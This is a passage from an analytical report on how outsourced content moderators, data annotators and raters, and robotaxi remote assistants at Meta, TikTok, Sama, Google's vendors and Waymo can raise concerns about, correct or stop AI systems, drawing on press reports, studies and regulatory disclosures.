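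The best-known figures on moderators' pace come from IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025), in which Eiffel Abedin of the human rights organisation Equidem quotes a moderator in Colombia whose employer worked for Meta and for ByteDance, TikTok's owner. He said a normal shift meant 700 to 1,000 cases, at an average of 7 to 12 seconds each. Equidem interviewed 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, but these figures come from one man, so they need some care.

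The figures are also hard to reconcile. A thousand cases at seven seconds each take just under two hours, and 700 at twelve seconds each take two hours and twenty minutes. Over an eight-hour shift, 700 to 1,000 cases would leave 29 to 41 seconds for each. Perhaps the shorter times cover only the decision, and loading, breaks and other tasks fill the rest of the shift. Even 41 seconds gives a moderator little time to find out what a new nickname means.

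### Facebook in Myanmar

The best-known case of local knowledge failing to reach a platform is Myanmar, where hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, spread on Facebook before and during the army's campaign against them. In August 2018, Reuters reported that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese. Facebook later had Accenture, another outsourcing firm, run a team in Kuala Lumpur, which by mid-2018 had about sixty people for some 18 million users in Myanmar.

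Outsourcing does not explain all of this. Reuters also found that researchers and a technology entrepreneur who knew Myanmar had warned Facebook's own staff several times from 2013 onwards, some of them in person at its Californian headquarters. These warnings reached the company that wrote the rules without passing through a vendor, and the company did too little about them.

Paul Barrett nevertheless put much of the blame for bad moderation on outsourcing. In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a 2020 report for New York University's Stern business school, he argued that platforms used vendors to keep moderation at the margins of the company. He urged them to employ moderators directly and to double their number. Myanmar supports the call for more moderators more clearly than the call for direct employment. Two Burmese speakers would have been too few whoever employed them, but direct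 employees might have found it easier to get the attention of the people writing policy.

### Counting moderators

European law now makes shortages like this easier to spot. Under Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year on the people who moderate content for their European service. They must break the numbers down by official EU language and describe the moderators' qualifications, language skills, training and support. Article 15 covers automated moderation, including its accuracy and possible error rate. Meta's (2025) report on Facebook for the first half of 2025 covers both articles.

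TikTok's numbers have changed the most visibly:

| Period | TikTok's moderators for the EU |
|---|---|
| October to December 2023 | 6,287 |
| January to June 2024 | 6,354 |
| July to December 2025 | 3,674 |
| January to June 2026 | 3,738 |

The first two figures come from Kroet's *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (2024), and the last comes from Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). The 2025 figure is calculated from the 64 moderators TikTok has added since. The workforce shrank by 41% over two years.

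A company can employ more moderators and still lose language knowledge. TikTok's total number of moderators rose slightly in the first half of 2024, but Kroet found that it had cut its English, French and German moderators and added people with no assigned language. It had nobody dedicated to Maltese. A moderator with no particular language can recognise a beheading but will struggle to interpret a nickname. Other platforms also have language gaps. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares six companies' DSA figures with estimates of how much people post in each language. Smaller platforms left millions of EU users with no moderator for their national language. Across platforms, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators per unit of content than English.

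Article 42 of the DSA requires moderator counts by language but not by employer, so the figures do not show how many of TikTok's 3,738 moderators work for vendors. MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation* gives only a rough figure for Meta, putting the number of outside contractors in the thousands.

The number of removals is a poor guide to how moderators spend their time. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and Social Media Today reports that 94.1% of these removals involved no human review. That leaves about 6 million for 3,738 moderators, or roughly 13 each per working day. They probably spend most of their time on other work, such as appeals and posts they decide to leave up.

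### Replacing the vendor with a model

Meta (2026) said in March that it would deploy more advanced AI for moderation and rely less on outside vendors over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that had supplied moderators. Meta said it would switch only where the new systems consistently did better than its existing methods. In early tests, the systems detected twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages.

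In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over half of the requests that would have gone to human reviewers, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta aimed to raise that share to 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), which also cites Axios, overstates this as a target for nearly all content. Vendors whose contracts came up for renewal were the first to lose work. Meta denied that it was doing this to save money and pointed to better quality.

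Some of Meta's staff disagreed. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports an insider's complaint that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that oversight was too limited for such a fast change. In November, employees told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" were left to moderate Meta's platforms. They also said the AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

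Meta replied that, in its latest tests, the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average when enforcing the company's rules, and found 10% more real violations. Meta had earlier said that more than 90% of removals on Facebook were correct, according to Social Media Today. That figure includes automated removals, so it is only a rough stand-in for human reviewers. If people remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly, the AI would remove 990 correctly and 87 by mistake, which would be better for users on both counts.

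However, an average can hide worse results in some languages. Suppose people make 90 mistakes in widely spoken languages and 10 in the rest. If the AI makes 20% fewer in the first group and 50% more in the second, it makes 72 and 15, or 87 in total, which is also 13% fewer. Meta's result and its employees' complaints about other languages could therefore both be true. Meta could show whether they are by publishing its results for each language.

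TikTok has been making similar cuts. In August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). TikTok tells critics that its moderation is already 97% automated. It removed more than 188 million videos worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, told Elton that people are there to protect the public from what the algorithm misses. The 97% figure doesn't measure how much the algorithm misses, because it counts only videos that TikTok removed.

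According to Social Media Today, TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 proved correct. If that rate held in the first half of 2026, about 2.3 million of its automated removals in the EU were mistakes. Human moderators may well have done worse, but that still leaves many mistakes for someone to correct.

### Who can correct the model?

Replacing the vendor makes correction easier in one respect, because no contract separates Meta's experts from the system they need to fix. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), these experts write the policies, train the models and measure their performance. The vendor's moderators never had authority over rules or models, so little of that authority is lost when they leave. They did have some authority over individual posts, and they saw a great many.

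The new system may well handle the lamp-seller post better. Meta says its models can pick up fast-changing and regional code words, and a capable language model could work out the nickname from other posts about the market, even in a language for which no vendor had staff. If the model misses the threat, the shopkeepers can report the post, although a model may review the report too. If the model wrongly removes a shopkeeper's own post quoting the threat, the shopkeeper can appeal. Meta promises that people will make the final decision when someone appeals the loss of an account, but it makes no such promise for a single removed post.

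Meta also needs to find out when the model is going wrong, and it takes few people to detect common mistakes. If someone rechecks 1,000 random decisions in a given language each month, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% will show up as about 40 mistakes instead of 20. One person could do the checking in a couple of days. But if one decision in 100,000 concerns a lamp-seller threat, these monthly samples will include one about every eight years. A hundred moderators reviewing 800 posts a day each would see one most days, and more often if the classifier sent them suspicious posts. This helps only if somebody asks the moderators what they have seen, so a platform that never had a route for such reports loses less by dismissing them.

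Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions, including decisions on appeals. Those decisions may reflect the habits of departing moderators who had only seconds to choose. If the training data includes moderators deleting every highlighted word, a model may learn to do the same. With fewer people making decisions, Meta will have fewer new examples to correct it, unless its own experts supply them.

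Correction can also come from outside, for example from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation. The Board welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and less horrific material for human reviewers, but its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, warned in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that AI still struggles with sarcasm and coded language. They asked for regular audits of real performance and for Meta to publish test results across different cultures and conflict zones, though they cannot force Meta to do either. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company has committed to implementing 80% of the Board's 326 recommendations or to exploring whether it can.

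The same reports describe a bug in Meta's system that, late in 2025, briefly more than doubled the number of posts the company removed by mistake. Even if a hundred thousand users won their appeals against such removals, the bug would remain. Someone has to notice that the appeals have a common cause and reach the engineers who can fix it. That should be easier inside one company, but one of the employees who spoke to the Guardian had tried repeatedly to contact certain teams about a problem before learning that Meta had disbanded them.

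## What happens when annotators and raters notice a problem?

Annotators and raters, who label a model's training data and judge its answers, can't take down a post or release a payment. An annotator usually decides only which label to give a picture. If the labels don't fit, or the picture should never have been sent to her, she can only tell someone. Vendors tend to have a way for annotators to ask which label to use, but a way to ask whether anyone should be doing the work is much harder to find.

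### Instructions down, questions up

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, describe several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies in the summer of 2019. The Buenos Aires company employed about 200 data workers, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. The Sofia company had three salaried staff and about sixty freelancers, nearly all of them refugees from the Middle East. The 24 interviews also included managers at larger vendors and staff at a Berlin company that buys labelled images.

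In one Sofia project, a Spanish client sent photographs of damaged cars, a PDF of step-by-step instructions and its own labelling software. Eva, the vendor's founder, dealt with the client. Ali, an annotator who also ran the project, translated her briefing into Arabic and answered questions over Slack. The annotators picked the damaged part from a menu, drew an outline around the damage and graded how bad it was. Eva believed the client was building an app for insurance claims. Ali didn't know what the labels were for and hadn't asked, so he could check whether an outline followed the instructions but not whether the instructions suited the app.

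Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, cover a wider range of work. They studied an Argentine vendor they call Alamo and three online platforms used by Venezuelan workers. They analysed 210 instruction documents and held 55 interviews, 41 with data workers and the rest with vendors' managers and the people who commission the work. The same Argentine quality analyst and the same Bulgarian founder appear in both studies, so the two aren't independent confirmations.

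Together they show these routes for a question:

| Where | Who hears it |
|---|---|
| Vendor in Buenos Aires | A reviewer, then the team leader, then a quality analyst, then the client's contact |
| Vendor in Sofia | Ali, then Eva, then the client |
| Tasksource, a platform | Coaches, during unpaid training; other workers, in online groups |
| Workerhub and Clickrating, platforms | Other workers, in online groups |

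At Alamo, a vendor in Buenos Aires, a question takes four steps to reach the client, and only the last step is between two companies. Miceli and Posada found that workers' concerns rarely reached the client because the vendor's own hierarchy filtered them out. This finding is evidence against long hierarchies at least as much as against outsourcing. Workers on the platforms had no way to send the client feedback.

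### Whose reading of the picture wins

In both studies, the client's interpretation prevails. Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, was once certain of her interpretation until the client told the team it was all wrong. She concluded that she had been wrong all along. When Miceli and colleagues asked people at several vendors what "quality" meant, the answers amounted to doing what the client expects. A machine-learning engineer in Germany told the researchers that noise, meaning bad data, is whatever doesn't fit your guidelines. By that definition, an annotator who finds a gap in the guidelines and labels accordingly has produced noise.

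There are good reasons to let the client decide. The client knows what the product is for, and a dataset is of little use if each annotator defines "van" differently. Annotators often wanted more instruction. When a prospective client asked the Buenos Aires team to create its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, the team worried about what the client had in mind, and the quality analyst tried to guess.

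Annotators are well placed to notice some errors in their instructions. For a face-recognition project in Sofia, the client's list of ethnicities was Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. The list had no obvious label for an Arab, though almost every annotator at the firm came from the Middle East. The age groups also overlapped, so a man of 65 was both a "man" and an "old man". Ali recalled that nobody had asked him anything about this project. A client who heard no questions could easily have assumed the list was fine.

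Nobody asked about the labels. The annotators told the researchers that the labels were obvious, and perhaps they thought so, but many spoke too little English to explain themselves at length in the interviews. Their short deadlines may also have discouraged questions. Anna, an intern at the firm, suspected that clients prefer vendors that don't ask too many questions.

Sometimes annotators notice a problem and follow the client anyway. Gonzalo, who labelled hate speech for Workerhub, said the client would not count a call to kick Latinos out as hateful, though a Latino reader would. If he labelled it as hateful, the client would mark his work as wrong.

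### Warning each other instead

Platform workers who can't reach the client can still tell one another about problems. Yolima, who worked for Tasksource, told Miceli and Posada that workers use Facebook and WhatsApp groups to warn each other off tasks with bugs, because a bug can mark a correct answer as a mistake. This protects the workers in the group, but the client still gets data from the faulty task, produced by whoever missed the message, and never learns that anyone spotted the bug.

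Rejecting bad material can also cost a worker money. One set of instructions covered scans from LiDAR, a laser sensor that self-driving cars use to measure distance. Workers had to check each scene for stationary objects that seemed to drift, and cancel the task if the drift made an object at least 0.3 metres too large. This gave them the power to keep faulty data out of the training set, but the instructions warned that they would not be paid for work on such a scene. A worker who notices the drift after an hour can cancel and lose the hour's pay, or finish the task and risk someone finding the fault.

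Software does much of the managing on these platforms. It scores the answers, and workers with low scores risk a ban. Workers can withdraw their pay only after earning a minimum of $5 to $12, and anyone banned before reaching it loses the money. Average earnings were about $20 a week, so a ban at $11 could cost more than half a week's income. Olivia, a Tasksource worker with diabetes, paid for her insulin with her earnings, so she had little reason to risk correcting a client.

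### What secrecy agreements do to a question

Secrecy agreements limit what workers can be told as well as what they can say. Alamo's most important client, an e-commerce corporation, wanted pictures of identity documents to train a model that detects forgeries. Alamo asked its workers to photograph their own documents and their relatives'. Some were uneasy and asked what the pictures were for. A manager told Miceli and Posada that managers had to reassure the workers without revealing much of the client's idea, because Alamo had signed a non-disclosure agreement. This happened even with a client that took unusual care, drafted instructions jointly with Alamo and paid for training.

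Some secrecy is plainly justified, especially to protect the workers whose identity documents went into that dataset. But an agreement covering everything an annotator sees also stops her from asking an outsider whether the work is legal. On the Venezuelan platforms, contracts and non-disclosure agreements were in English, which many workers read poorly, so they often signed without knowing exactly what they had promised.

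A worker may not know whose information she is keeping confidential. *Where does AI come from?* (2025), a study of data work in Europe, Africa and Latin America, found layers of contractors, brokers and suppliers around workers in France and, to a lesser extent, in Venezuela. It calls the result "deep labour", after the many-layered networks of deep learning.

### Meta's smart glasses

Annotators at Sama, a vendor with headquarters in San Francisco and a large office in Nairobi, described and categorised images and video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses so that Meta's AI could learn to interpret them. Meta sold more than seven million pairs of the glasses in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*.

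The annotators described seeing people undress, use the toilet and have sex, and also seeing bank cards. The Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published their accounts on 27 February 2026, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses say they see users’ most intimate*. One annotator met the reporters in a Nairobi hotel and was nervous that his employer would find out, according to a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026). He thought the people in the videos didn't know, because otherwise they wouldn't have been recording. PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* (2026) reports that others felt unable to refuse assignments.

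The annotator could see the bedroom but not the wearer's privacy settings. Fortune (2026) reports that the footage came from users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. A wearer might well have opted in without realising that a person would watch the footage. The people around the wearer had not opted in to anything. Meta could look up the settings and change what it sent to Nairobi, but it would have needed to know what annotators there were seeing.

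It is unclear whether the annotators told Meta before they told the newspapers. The Next Web states that they had no mechanism for flagging footage they believed was recorded without consent, but gives no source. If that is correct, they went to the press because they had nowhere else to go, but if a mechanism existed and Meta ignored their reports, the fault is Meta's.

Meta paused its work with Sama and then ended the contract. Sama tried to persuade Meta to reconsider but failed. On 16 April, Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi, most of whom worked on the Meta project, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. The Next Web reports that the workers received six days' notice.

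The UK's Information Commissioner's Office had already written to Meta in early March, asking how it processes, stores and reviews footage from the glasses. HapaKenya (2026) reports that Kenya's data protection commissioner opened an investigation into whether the collection of footage complies with Kenyan law, and that more than 150 organisations signed a letter supporting it. American consumers sued Meta for advertising the glasses as private, and Hong (2026), in *‘Feeding the beast’*, describes a further lawsuit in September over the use of the glasses to train AI. These proceedings concern the people in the footage, and none is reported to examine whether an annotator could have raised concerns at work.

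Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have called for a common EU position on smart glasses. Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* that member states are also backing changes to EU data protection law that could make it easier to train AI on recordings from the glasses. If those changes pass, annotators may see more footage of this kind.

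TIME (2026) reported in November that Sama was liquidating, so any record the company kept of what its annotators asked or reported may now be harder to obtain.

### Was it retaliation?

Meta's motive is not on record, although the dates, redundancy notices and public statements are. Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards, but did not say which standards or when it had reached that view. Sama said it was surprised and disappointed, and that Meta had never told it of any shortfall. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was punishing the workers for speaking out, and said the standards it was enforcing were "standards of secrecy". According to The Next Web, Meta did not respond to this.

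The timing supports Wambalo, since the notices came less than seven weeks after the newspapers published. But the same reports would have given Meta other reasons to leave. It may have decided that Sama handled intimate footage carelessly, or, as HapaKenya suggests, it may have wanted some distance from Nairobi. The explanations also overlap. If Meta's standard was that annotators may not disclose anything they see, the workers broke it by talking to reporters, and enforcing it would be hard to distinguish from punishing the disclosure.

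Meta's assessments of Sama from before 27 February could settle some of this. Good assessments would weaken Meta's explanation, while recorded failures would weaken Wambalo's. It would also help to know whether Meta sent the same footage to another vendor under the same conditions.

In a similar dispute in Spain, Telus International, which moderated content for Meta in Barcelona, laid off 2,062 people in 2025 and cited the end of its Meta contract. More than half of them had started legal action over alleged pay discrimination. The main unions agreed to the layoff terms, but a minority union, FIST, has asked a court to cancel the layoffs, which it calls retaliation, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

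In both cities the client ended a contract and the vendor dismissed the workers. Retaliation would be hard to prove even if it happened, because the client can say that it dismissed nobody and the vendor that it had no work left to give them. Annotators elsewhere can see that several people in Nairobi talked and that more than a thousand lost their jobs, which may deter them from speaking up even without proof of retaliation.

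### When the vendor walked away

Four years earlier, Sama itself had ended a contract. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had hired Sama in late 2021 to label text describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, so that the labels could be used to train a filter for ChatGPT. The three contracts were worth about $200,000. Around three dozen workers in Kenya did the labelling and took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour.

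One of those workers asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label a story as sexual violence, because it was unclear whether a character had consented to sex. The documents that TIME saw contain her question but no reply, so the question reached OpenAI but may not have been answered.

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot, collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images. Sama classified some in its own records as images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal to possess in the United States. Sama said that the agreement did not mention illegal content and that OpenAI sent further instructions naming illegal categories only after the work had begun. OpenAI said it had never wanted images of child abuse, called the matter a miscommunication, and said it had not opened the files in question.

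The contract alone could not have settled who authorised the work, because the request had changed along the way. Sama blamed and dismissed the employees who had passed the instruction down from OpenAI, saying they had not put the new request through the proper channels. The two companies still disagreed about what the instruction had been.

By Sama's account, its East African team raised concerns with executives right away, and the executives stopped the pilot and cancelled all of Sama's work for OpenAI, eight months early. Sama may have had other reasons for cancelling, because TIME had published a damaging story about its moderation work for Facebook that same month. A vendor can refuse a client, which a single annotator can hardly do. When the work ended, most of the workers moved to projects that paid less, and some lost their jobs.

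### Rating Google's answers

The raters who check Google's AI through GlobalLogic, a vendor owned by Hitachi, are mostly in the United States and work in English. Their pay started at $16 an hour in 2025, far more than Sama's annotators in Nairobi earned, so distance and very low wages explain less here than they might there. Varsha Bansal interviewed ten of these workers for the Guardian in September 2025, and many of their complaints were about time and information.

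One rater said her time limit for reading, fact-checking and rating a response of about 500 words fell from thirty minutes to fifteen. Another said the guidelines changed too quickly to apply consistently, and raters had no idea how Google used their work. When two raters disagreed, they met to reach a consensus, and in her experience the more domineering one bullied the other into changing the answer. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, who joined in 2024, said managers first told her to put quality before speed. Two months later, a supervisor told her to get her numbers done and not to worry about what she was putting out.

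Raters had also lost a simple way to signal that they lacked the expertise to judge a prompt. According to TechCrunch, they could once skip such prompts. In December 2024, new guidelines required them to rate the parts they understood and add a note saying that they didn't know the field. The note can help if someone reads it, but a skip would have sent the prompt to somebody else.

Google replied that its suppliers employ the raters, and that their ratings are one of many aggregated data points that help measure its systems but do not directly affect its algorithms or models. Aggregation limits the harm that one careless rating can do, but it can also hide a careful rater's warning. If ninety-nine raters pass an answer about chemotherapy and the hundredth, a former pharmacist, sees that the dose is dangerous, the answer will still get a good average rating.

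Later that month Bansal reported in WIRED that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 of these workers in at least two rounds. Two had complained to the US labour board that they lost their jobs unfairly, one for raising pay transparency and the other for speaking up for himself and his colleagues. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for working conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. The complaints were about employment, not wrong answers from the AI, but a rater deciding whether to report a wrong answer may still worry about losing their job.

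### Warnings nobody hears about

The public cases can't show how often warnings fail, because they come from people who were angry or frightened enough to talk to a reporter or a lawyer. If a Sama annotator had reported a bathroom video in 2025 and Meta had quietly built a filter to keep such clips out of the queue, no newspaper would have written about it.

Readers can't tell from press coverage how often vendors and clients settle the concerns that annotators raise. Two unsettled concerns could reach the press in a year whether vendors and clients had settled 90 out of 100 concerns or none out of 10.

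Academic fieldwork is also biased. The companies that gave Miceli and colleagues access were "impact sourcing" firms, which deliberately hire poor or vulnerable people, and the researchers chose them partly because they responded most openly. More secretive vendors may well treat questions worse. The researchers found their platform interviewees through workers' online groups, so they were bound to meet people who share warnings with each other.

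Warnings that have been resolved leave some records, but outsiders seldom see them. Alamo recorded the changes that clients made to their instructions, partly to protect itself from later complaints. It also sent clients monthly reports that included the problems its teams had met, though some clients never looked at these reports. With such records from fifty projects, a researcher could count how many problems reached the client and how many led to a new instruction.

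Changes to the instructions can also show that someone noticed a problem. One document that Miceli and Posada collected told workers how to label pedestrians who were walking or sitting. A later version, headed "UPDATE!!", added a label for people lying down. Somebody had noticed that people sleep in the street, and a person who could change the instructions had found out. The document does not record whether an annotator noticed it first.

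## Can a remote assistant employed by a vendor correct or stop the machine?

Remote assistants deal with machines already on the street, unlike annotators, who work on data that a model will use later. Robotaxi companies use remote assistants to get driverless cars through situations the software can't settle alone, such as a blocked street. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, is both developer and deployer because it builds its driving software and runs the cars. Vendors supervise its remote assistants in the Philippines, so one contract separates those assistants from Waymo.

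### How an agent answers a car

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote assistants. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, replied in a letter to Markey (2026). Suppose a removal van blocks the street in front of a Waymo car. By McNamara's account, this is what happens:

1. The car's software sends a request for help. It may do so even when it could carry on confidently without an answer.
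2. Waymo's system gives the request to a free agent with a certificate for that type of task. Some tasks are simple, such as checking whether the car is clean. Suggesting a path around an obstacle is harder.
3. The software stays in control of the car while it waits. In the vast majority of cases it settles the question before the agent answers.
4. The agent answers the question or suggests a path, on average within seconds of the request.
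5. The software compares the suggestion with current conditions on the road and can follow, delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, the car holds back from a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it.
6. The agent returns to a pool and takes the next request, which may come from any car in the fleet.

Agents do not watch the cars between requests. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring and intervention, and Waymo leaves nearly all the monitoring to the car's software. If the software classifies a closed road as open with high confidence, it may never send a request, and no agent will see the mistake. McNamara also does not describe any control that would let an ordinary agent stop a car that has not sent a request.

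This makes sense, because a person watching dozens of cars would miss a lot and couldn't brake in time for a child who runs into the road. McNamara writes that remote assistance isn't meant for avoiding collisions, which the software has to do by itself.

### Advice or driving?

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes or accelerates a car from a distance. But if a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent in the United States can use a tool to prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, nobody had used this tool outside training.

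Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, gives its operators more control. In Tesla's reply to Markey, Karen Steakley writes that operators can nudge a car forwards or backwards, restart its systems and change its destination. As a last resort, they can take direct control of a car that has stopped or is barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. This lets them move a stranded car out of a bad spot without waiting for someone to arrive. But they can't connect to a car whenever they like, because Tesla's internal software assigns the connections.

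Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years, thinks Waymo draws the line between advice and driving in the wrong place. Waymo told a Senate hearing that an agent's information is just one additional input. Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer. He argues that drivers have to know what colour a traffic light is, so an agent who supplies the colour is doing part of the driving, and he points to a reported Waymo mishap that involved this.

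Koopman's argument is persuasive for questions of fact. If the agent wrongly answers "green" and the car goes, it hardly matters that the agent wasn't driving the car directly. The argument is weaker when the agent suggests a path, because the car can check for itself whether something is in the way.

### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The cars drove over four million miles a week and gave over 400,000 rides.

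These figures limit how much help the cars can be getting. Seventy agents working around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, which is at most 106 seconds per ride, or about 11 seconds per mile. A mile in city traffic might take four minutes. At that pace, even if agents never paused between requests, they would be helping a given car for less than 5% of its time on the road.

An average like this is a poor guide to a bad day. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 reportedly stalled about 1,500 Waymo cars, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese. If 70 agents had been on duty, each would have had about 21 stalled cars to handle while the rest of the fleet kept sending requests. Emergency responders who tried to reach robotaxi companies reportedly waited up to 53 minutes.

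The staffing figures are also dated. Waymo served six American cities in February and had deployed cars to 15 by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

About half of the agents work in two cities in the Philippines, and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. McNamara writes that vendors oversee the agents abroad "with direct Waymo supervision". Supervisors help agents during the shift and, with Waymo's programme managers, check samples of their work. The agents need a Philippine driving licence, a clean record and good English, and Waymo trains them on the road rules where the cars drive.

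Only the Event Response Team, a group of senior agents in the United States, handles the most complex events. Authority is divided roughly as follows:

| | Other agents, in either country | Event Response Team | Waymo's managers and engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question from the car | Answer it, if certified for the task | Answer it, if certified for the task | Decide which questions the car sends |
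| A car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road | Can suggest a path | Can also make it creep onto the shoulder | Decide who may use the tool |
| A collision | Hand it over | Deals with police and riders, arranges towing | Decide the procedure |
| A fault in the driving software | No authority described | No authority described | Can change the software |

In a crash in Santa Monica, California, a remote agent had no part in stopping the car but was useful afterwards. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old ran out between two cars near her school, and a Waymo car braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. The car came to rest almost immediately. The agent, who was in Novi,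 Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came.

Keeping such events in one team makes sense, because few agents would see enough crashes to become good at handling them. It also means that an agent in the Philippines who is the first to see something serious has to pass it on. Having four centres in different places also helps Waymo, because its system automatically moves the work to another centre if one fails.

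### Correctness and handling time

Waymo judges its agents by correctness and handling time. Team leaders coach them monthly, using samples of their past answers. Agents who make a mistake lose their certification at once and must retrain before they can return to live work.

Suppose an agent is looking at a blurred picture of a sign that might be a temporary road closure. Another ten seconds would help her read it but count against her handling time. If she guesses wrong, she loses her certification. These incentives are better than those of a vendor's fraud reviewer who is judged only on speed, because they give the agent a strong reason to look carefully. How she weighs speed against accuracy depends on how fast Waymo expects her to be and how often it catches mistakes, and McNamara gives neither figure.

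Instant decertification removes agents who give cars bad answers, but it can also discourage agents from admitting mistakes that nobody has sampled. The practice doesn't seem to result from outsourcing, because Tesla employs all its operators directly and also takes them off active duty for coaching when an audit finds a gap in their knowledge.

An agent may also notice that the software keeps sending the same unnecessary question, or one that is easy to misread. If she is scored on correctness and handling time, she gets no credit for reporting this. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes a route for such reports at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. Employees can report safety concerns to a separate safety department, which tracks each report until someone resolves it, and Aurora forbids retaliation. Waymo may well have something similar, but it declined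 to publish its escalation procedures when Markey asked all seven companies for theirs.

Aurora can make that promise directly because its assistants are its employees. A vendor's agent would need it from both Waymo and the vendor.

### Seven companies compared

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office in March 2026, compares the seven companies' replies. The table gives one-way signal delays in milliseconds (ms).

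| Company | Where assistants work | Who employs or oversees them | Delay | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Aurora employs them | Not given | None |
| May Mobility | Michigan | May Mobility employs them | 100–140 ms, 500 at worst | None |
| Motional | Nevada | Not stated | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 back | None |
| Nuro | United States | Not stated | 200 ms | None |
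| Tesla | Texas, California | Tesla employs them | Not given | Up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Vendors oversee those abroad; not stated for the US | 150 ms from the US, 250 from abroad | Tool for creeping at 2 mph |
| Zoox | United States | Not stated | 333 ms at worst | None |

Waymo is the only one of these companies to use assistants overseas, and the only one where many assistants have no American driving licence. Markey's office regards both as safety risks and stresses that the delay is two-thirds longer from the Philippines than from the United States.

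The delay is a weak argument against Waymo's arrangement. If the whole exchange takes five seconds, an extra 100 ms each way makes it 4% longer, and the agent spends most of the five seconds reading and answering. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. An operator steering a Tesla would need a fast connection much more than an agent answering a question about a parked van would.

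The licence is a better argument, because an agent who doesn't know a local traffic rule can give a wrong answer even over a perfect connection. Waymo's training on local road rules may fill that gap. Comparing correctness scores between the American and Philippine centres would help show whether it does.

None of the seven companies disclosed how often people help its vehicles. McNamara argued that the number of requests is a poor guide to the software's performance, since the cars resolve most of them without an answer. This is fair, but Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed the car's driving plan, and Waymo kept that figure confidential too. An outsider would need to know how often the agents contradict the software, how often the software rejects their answers, and which of them was right to judge whether the agents are effective overseers.

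Motional came closest to answering. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles, and that share has since dropped to about 6% as the software has got better at changing lanes. Motional did not disclose the total number of interactions, so these figures show that the software has improved at one task but not how often it still needs help.

### A school bus in Austin

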